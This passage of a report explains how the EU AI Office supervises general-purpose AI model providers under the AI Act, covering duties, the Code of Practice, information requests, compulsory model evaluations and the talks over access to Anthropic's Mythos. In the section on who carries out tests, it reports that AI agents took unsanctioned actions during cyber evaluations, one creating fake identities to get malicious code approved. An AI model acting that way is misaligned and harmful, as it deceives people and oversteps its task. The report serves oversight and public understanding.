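# How the EU AI Office enforces AI rules: supervision, turnover-based fines and fixed penalty caps

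## What the AI Office is and which rules it enforces

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It enforces the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

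Most of the companies concerned have their headquarters outside Europe, but Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article's current wording. A "provider" here is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name.

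The Act sets different duties for AI models and AI systems, and in many cases a different authority supervises each. A system is the finished product that people use, such as ChatGPT. It combines a trained model, such as one of the GPT models, with an interface and other software.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

According to *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, a general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks however it reaches the market, and can work as part of a variety of other companies' systems or applications. "Significant generality" is open to interpretation, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn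 text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather stays outside the definition even if its training took more. As a rough criterion, the guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 3 links this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

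One of the two ways a model can enter this group is through the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its total training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A common approximation, which the Commission's guidelines also use, multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it is trained on). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training computation is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

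A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computation threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The other way is designation by the Commission, which may decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation matters because computation is easy to check but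 only a rough proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold will miss some models that deserve the stricter regime. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

### The duties of providers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model and contains four main duties:

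- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and supply it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the notices by which rightsholders opt out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

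Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

Of these duties, the training summary is the easiest for outsiders to check, because providers must publish it. OpenAI said it was publishing such summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in its informal compliance talks.

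Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over models, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

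If a model's weights are stolen, for example, the provider has to report the breach to the AI Office "without undue delay". Weights are the parameter values that result from training, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook for such duties, the first report is due within five days of discovery. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed.

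### When the rules apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), Mätzler describes supervision during that first year as very cooperative. His firm saw it first-hand as EU representative for model providers.

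Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, gets this extra time, but GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, does not. The extra time matters less with each new generation, since developers replace their leading models several times a year.

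The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed parts of the AI Act but did not change the dates for its rules on models. News coverage has often described the Act as postponed without making this distinction. The Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The reasons given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, neither of which affected the rules for models.

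### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 do not specify what counts as "state-of-the-art" evaluation or an adequate copyright policy, and the Code of Practice provides much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, then confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

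The Code has three chapters. Two of them, Transparency and Copyright, correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and signatories generally have 14 days to answer a request for the relevant parts, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Signatories to the Copyright chapter commit to respecting rightsholders' opt-outs, reducing the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and giving rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

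The third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55, so it applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, identifies systemic risks and works out scenarios in which they might occur. Some commitments also cover how the company is organised internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who hold these responsibilities must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

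Signing the code of practice is voluntary. As of September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow and smaller firms such as Almawave, LINAGORA and Pleias. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies on the list on 1 August 2025. Only small companies have left since, such as Accexible, which was still listed in April 2026.

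xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused the Code altogether on 18 July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list. A separate and much more popular code, on the labelling of AI-generated content, has some 190 signatories, and a company's name on that one says nothing about how it handles systemic risk.

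The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they keep to the Code, which gives them a more predictable standard. Other providers are subject to the same articles of the AI Act but have to prove compliance in some other way, which could take more time and effort, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for European harmonised standards, and the Code's own statement of objectives recognises that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. UGGC Avocats therefore seems to overstate the benefit of signing when it describes a presumption of compliance for signatories.

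The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

### A function of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Unlike an EU agency such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA, it has no legal personality, budget or management board of its own. The definition in Article 3, quoted in full in SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, describes the Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the AI rules. Under the same definition, references to the AI Office are to be read as references to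 the Commission. An order or a fine from the AI Office is therefore legally an act of the Commission, and a company that wants to challenge it must sue the Commission.

The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the Act itself was in force, and announced its structure that May; Eunews (2024) gave 16 June as the date it was to become operational. It sits in the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and Lucilla Sioli heads it. According to European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has more than 125 staff in six units:

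- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

Only two of these units focus on supervision. Regulation and Compliance coordinates with the member states to apply the Act uniformly. AI Safety, known inside the Commission as A3, checks how the developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on reporting by Politico, recounts that A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission gave the post to Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct background in AI safety. The other units mostly promote research and the use of AI, so the office both supervises the industry and encourages it. The office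 also has two advisers, one for international affairs and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who supports the testing and evaluation of models.

Several outside bodies advise the Office. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board. The Board's opinions carry some legal weight, for example in the assessment of codes of practice, and in November 2026 it adopted rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel for two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects. A warning from the panel can also lead the Commission to designate a model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

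The Advisory Forum is broader and less specialised. It has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, chosen from more than 700 applicants. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* lists the EU's fundamental rights agency, ENISA and the three European standards bodies as permanent members. The forum has two elected co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. Signatories of the Code meet the Office separately in a taskforce the Office chairs. None of these bodies can open a case or impose a fine.

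### Who supervises what

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. The OECD describes the Office as the sole competent authority for model providers in the EU. A national regulator that suspects a model provider of breaking Article 53 can bring the matter to the Commission but cannot itself fine the provider under that article.

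The Omnibus changed which AI systems the AI Office supervises. Previously, the Office could supervise a system only if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and the Act did not make that competence explicitly exclusive. The new Article 75(1), printed in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the competence exclusive and extends it to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same undertaking, the EU-law term for an economic unit such as a parent company with its subsidiaries. It also covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

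| What is supervised | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI systems built on a model from the same provider or undertaking | The AI Office, with the exceptions listed in Article 75(1) |
| AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated very large platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| AI systems used by EU institutions and bodies | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
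| All other AI systems, including the exceptions | National authorities |

The exceptions cover four kinds of system:

- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices and machinery;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in an electricity grid;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where Article 74(6) assigns them to a specialised supervisor;
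- systems for the administration of justice.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the exceptions exist because responsibility should stay with the national authority where a sector already has its own supervisor. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it, the AI Office would supervise the model and the national financial supervisor would supervise the system. As drafted, the Article applies the exceptions only to the rule on systems and models from the same undertaking, not to systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

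Supervision of a single product is often split between the AI Office and national authorities. If a French start-up builds a legal research tool on one of Anthropic's models, the French authorities supervise the start-up for the tool, and the AI Office supervises Anthropic for the model. OpenAI, by contrast, answers to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT. National authorities probably supervise Microsoft's assistants where they run on OpenAI's models, since the two companies do not appear to form one undertaking, but the AI Office supervises the version inside Bing because Bing is a designated search engine.

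Companies that only use an AI system, which the Act calls deployers, generally remain under national supervision. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. A retailer that puts ChatGPT on its customer-service page therefore deals with its national authority about its own duties, while OpenAI deals with the AI Office about the same system.

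The Omnibus sets some rules for cases that involve both the AI Office and national authorities. A national authority with well-founded suspicions about a system in the Office's remit can ask the Office to assess it. The Office then has at most four months to say whether it will act or explain why it won't. Before the Office restricts a system or withdraws it from a national market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market. National authorities must help with inspections on their territory, so the Office's work there depends partly on them even where its competence is exclusive.

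## How the AI Office obtains information and tests models

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only ask developers for information, and it still prefers to ask. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help site for the AI Act, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice. In these talks, which began in 2025, the Office and providers discuss how the providers assess and reduce systemic risks and how they could improve. The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

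The Act also opens several other channels, which differ in who starts them and in what the provider has to hand over.

| Channel | Who starts it | What the provider must supply | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | The AI Office, by asking | Documents it must already have prepared | Possible fine |
| Serious-incident report (Article 55) | The provider | An account of the incident and possible corrective measures | Possible fine |
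| Complaint (Article 89) | A company that builds on the model | Nothing, unless the Commission follows up | Does not arise |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Nothing, unless the Commission follows up | Does not arise |
| Whistleblower tool | Someone who works for or with a provider | Nothing, unless the Commission follows up | Does not arise |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | Documents and answers by a deadline | Possible fine, also for false or incomplete answers |
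| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission, after consulting the AI Board | Access to the model | Possible fine |

### What providers report themselves

Developers write most of what the Office reads, starting with their technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf when they need it for their own supervision. For instance, the French authority supervising a legal research tool built on an Anthropic model could learn about the underlying model this way.

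Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must also give the Office their safety and security framework and prepare a Model Report for the Office before releasing each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, the tests it ran and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

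In Lisbon in November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Office was receiving incident reports but had no overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to report the incidents they know about, but it does much less about incidents they have missed.

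### Complaints, alerts and whistleblowers

Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, the provider explains why it counts as a downstream provider, gives its reasons for suspecting a breach of Articles 53 to 55, attaches evidence where it can, and emails a signed form to the Office.

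Such companies use the model on real tasks every day, so they are well placed to notice when its documentation is wrong. But they cannot complain anonymously, and a start-up whose only product runs on one developer's model may hesitate to accuse that developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, requires the Commission to let the complainant express its views before closing a case that began with a complaint.

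Individuals and organisations can also use the Office's general complaints tool, but it covers AI systems and excludes the duties of model providers. A novelist who suspects that a developer broke its own copyright policy by training a model on her books therefore has no formal right of complaint under the Act. She can still write to the Office, which may or may not act on her letter.

The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then choose to use its investigative powers, after informing the AI Board. The panel cannot demand documents from a company itself, but it can make a reasoned request to the Commission for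 those it needs for its work, and the Commission can send the company a request for information.

The whistleblower tool is for engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a provider. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and a secure inbox lets them track their report and answer questions without revealing who they are. The tool is probably the Office's best chance of learning about something a company has left out of its documents. But many people who work on frontier models live in the United States, where EU rules against retaliation are hard to enforce, so they would have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

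### Requests for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. A company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

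Sources differ on how soon a company that stays silent would face a fine. According to Mondaq, model providers must answer and can be fined for ignoring a request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a new request to a company that does not reply, and only then does the company risk a fine. The second account resembles EU competition law, where a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. The AI Act now makes the same distinction for the AI systems that the Office supervises. Mätzler reports that the Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information", so it may be following that practice for models as well. If so, an uncooperative company could delay its answer but would eventually have to give one.

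The Office has fewer ways to investigate a model than a system. Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, allows it to inspect the premises of a system's provider and interview people there. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent for models. If the Office doubts OpenAI's account of how it tested a model, it can ask further questions or test the model itself, but it cannot go to the company's offices and interview the people who ran the tests. It could inspect OpenAI in a case about ChatGPT, which is a system, but the interviews would have to concern the subject of that case.

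### The first requests, August 2026

The Office first requested information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler gives this date, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August, after an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week, so the Office cannot have first sent them on Saturday 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. The later dates in some accounts are those of public statements. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, and the Commission gave the press more detail on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

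The Commission sent one set of questions, on safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protected their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. The Commission included guidance on how an external evaluation should work, Virkkunen said in an October interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

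The other set, on copyright and training data, went to the companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered the Office's informal questions. Until then, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv.

Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq and Euractiv both report that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone, but in October Virkkunen put the numbers at about ten for safety and about 20 for copyright. The figure of more than 30 is therefore more likely to be the approximate total, which is how Borak (2026) uses it in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name any at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese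 firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

By November the companies had replied to the safety questions and the Office was analysing the answers. It had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during their tests. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

These requests were also an early test of the lighter scrutiny that signatories of the Code can expect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust, while other companies should expect more requests and have to provide more detail. Christoph suggested that visible differences in treatment could persuade companies such as Meta to sign. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, received requests in the first round. Virkkunen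 told Euractiv that some providers got no questions because the Office had been in very close dialogue with them in previous months. A company's record of cooperation may therefore affect its treatment more than its signature does, although signing also makes regular contact with the Office more likely.

### What access the Commission can demand

If written answers are insufficient, the Commission can test any general-purpose model under Article 92 to check whether its provider complies with the Act. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Before demanding access, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

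Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes, eight days after the enforcement powers themselves. Article 2 lists several kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

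- Application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. They are enough to test how the version that customers use behaves.
- Source code, the software written to train or run the model, which can show how filters and other safeguards work.
- Model weights. With these an evaluator can find out what a thief could do with the model, for example by training it further.
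- The infrastructure that hosts the model. This helps evaluators check its security and whether the model they are testing is the one the company has deployed.
- The ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use. This probably covers techniques in which researchers read or alter the values inside a model as it produces an answer.
- "Internal access", a term the regulation does not define.

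Evaluators may also get every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more. Those employees often work with versions that outsiders never see, such as a model before safety training, which will answer dangerous questions that the public version refuses. If a provider's own researchers use such a version, the provider could hardly argue that it is too sensitive for evaluators.

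The Commission must request access to a model through a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The access it requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, the Commission could justify demanding a model's weights to test whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks, but not to check whether the provider has published a training summary.

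Providers must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. For example, an automatic filter that blocks an account after several questions about pathogens would make it impossible to test for biological risks. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (the amount of work the model can handle in a given time). These requirements matter because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs, an evaluator who runs it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095). For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs. A provider that allowed only a few hundred runs a day could make the test practically useless without refusing access.

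The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the evaluators' work. Otherwise the provider could see which risks the Commission suspects and train the model to do well on the same questions. But logs also help a provider notice if someone steals data or misuses the access. The regulation allows the Commission to demand that logging be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

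A provider that needs more time can ask for an extension before the deadline, giving reasons. A provider that refuses access to its model risks a fine, but the Commission cannot take the model by force.

### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts through an open call, and can use that call to set up a list to choose from later without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's normal procurement procedures.

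Under Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation, when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts with the provider concerned or another provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because an evaluator who depends on repeat work from a regulator is not fully independent. Every expert must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

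The Commission has to take these links into account, but the regulation does not automatically exclude an expert who has them. A strict ban would be hard to apply, since few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them gained their experience working for the developers. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

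Experts must also keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft, and the tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during its cyber evaluations, according to Wright. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to persuade a software developer to approve malicious code in a real project. The institute contained the incident within about an hour.

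The Commission does not yet have its own finished facility for testing models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission said it was building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what providers told it. ENISA and the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, are developing a secure platform for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities, due by the end of 2026. The Commission also plans a separate EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office from 2027, according to its July press release (European Commission, 2026).

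Until these facilities are ready, evaluators may have to run large models on the developer's own computers because the models need so much memory. Even Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, while the eight AI chips in a typical 2024 server have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

### The negotiations over Mythos

In spring 2026, before the AI Office could compel anyone to provide access to a model, the Commission spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. It restricted the model to vetted organisations, at first mostly American companies, under its Project Glasswing programme. The UK's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos, but no EU institution was.

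OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access to its model Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested that access, its spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question. It was also undecided who would use OpenAI's model, though Regnier named the AI Office, ENISA and the Commission's digital department as possibilities.

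Pressure on Anthropic grew during May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Commission officials flew to San Francisco to argue their case, according to The Next Web. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access if needed once the Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

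Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access to Mythos. The two sides then had to agree on secure arrangements. In June the US government complicated this by barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company switched them off worldwide until the restriction ended on 30 June.

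The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the agency about a week after its release on 3 September. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* seems to overstate the AI Act's role by treating this outcome as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. The power to test models belongs to the Commission under Article 92 (not Article 55, as The Next Web says), whereas ENISA is a separate agency that does not enforce the Act against model providers. The Commission attributed the outcome to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. Its new powers had applied for more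 than five weeks by then and may have strengthened its position, but it has not said whether they played any part.

### How far the AI Office can check developers' claims

A developer's claim that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks is relatively easy to check, because evaluators with good access can test it directly. They can disprove the claim with one clear counterexample, but they cannot fully prove it, since a more skilful tester might find a way around the safeguards. Virkkunen acknowledged in October that evaluation was becoming harder as models became more advanced, and that it required great expertise and enough time.

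Claims about a company's past conduct are harder to verify. A model's weights contain no list of the works in its training data. If the model reproduces long passages of a novel, the developer probably trained it on that text, but failing to reproduce them proves very little. Testing the finished model also cannot show whether the company held back an embarrassing result or ignored a warning from its own staff. The Office depends on the company's records and on people willing to talk to answer such questions. It can compare the company's answers with its incident reports, complaints and information from whistleblowers, and a company that lies risks a fine if the Office finds a contradiction.

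Evaluators also need to know which configuration of a model they are testing, because the same model can behave very differently with different safeguards. The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission specify the components it wants and examine the hosting infrastructure, so a compulsory evaluation could identify the configuration more reliably than a voluntary arrangement, though the results would apply only to the version tested.

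Researchers at the think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house instead of relying on developers' attestations. They saw the talks over Mythos as a sign of weakness, because the EU had to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to European infrastructure. Since August the Commission has been able to order access under Article 92, which answers part of this criticism, but it cannot lift an American export restriction. If the US government again barred foreigners from using a model, the developer could not obey such an order without breaking US law.

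The Commission recognises this dependence. Its cybersecurity action plan of July 2026 describes access to frontier models as subject to "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", as quoted by The Record. In the plan, the Commission promises a blueprint for access by the end of 2026, with contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws that access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The plan has no legal force of its own, and the blueprint, which concerns the use of AI for cybersecurity, would not change the Commission's powers under Article 92.

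## From suspicion to decision: dialogue, orders and rights of defence

When the AI Office suspects that a provider has broken the rules or that a model is dangerous, the Commission has two powers it can use independently. Under Article 93 it can order the provider to change the model or take it off the market, and under Article 101 it can fine the provider. A fine requires a formal procedure with several safeguards for the provider, while an order requires much less, even though losing the EU market could cost a company more than any fine.

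### Dialogue and binding commitments

The Office has held informal technical compliance dialogues since 2025. Separately, the Act allows but does not require the Office to hold a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, demands access to a model or orders a measure.

In a structured dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a developer whose model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities might promise to limit that capability to vetted security teams.

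Christoph compared this mechanism to EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. By settling, the company avoids a fine and the Commission gets a change in the model without years of litigation, after which the model would probably be obsolete. But the Commission may settle for too little. Christoph warned that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, other providers would conclude that the Office was unwilling to confront them.

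Only commitments about systemic risk can be made binding, so a provider that has published an inadequate training summary can't settle in this way, although it can publish a better one. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment, because Article 101 does not list this as grounds for a fine. The Commission might treat the breach as a failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but commitments are offers from the provider rather than requests from the Commission. The Commission would probably be safer reopening the case, which the Implementing Regulation allows when a provider breaks its commitments, and pursuing the original infringement.

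### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The Act calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider:

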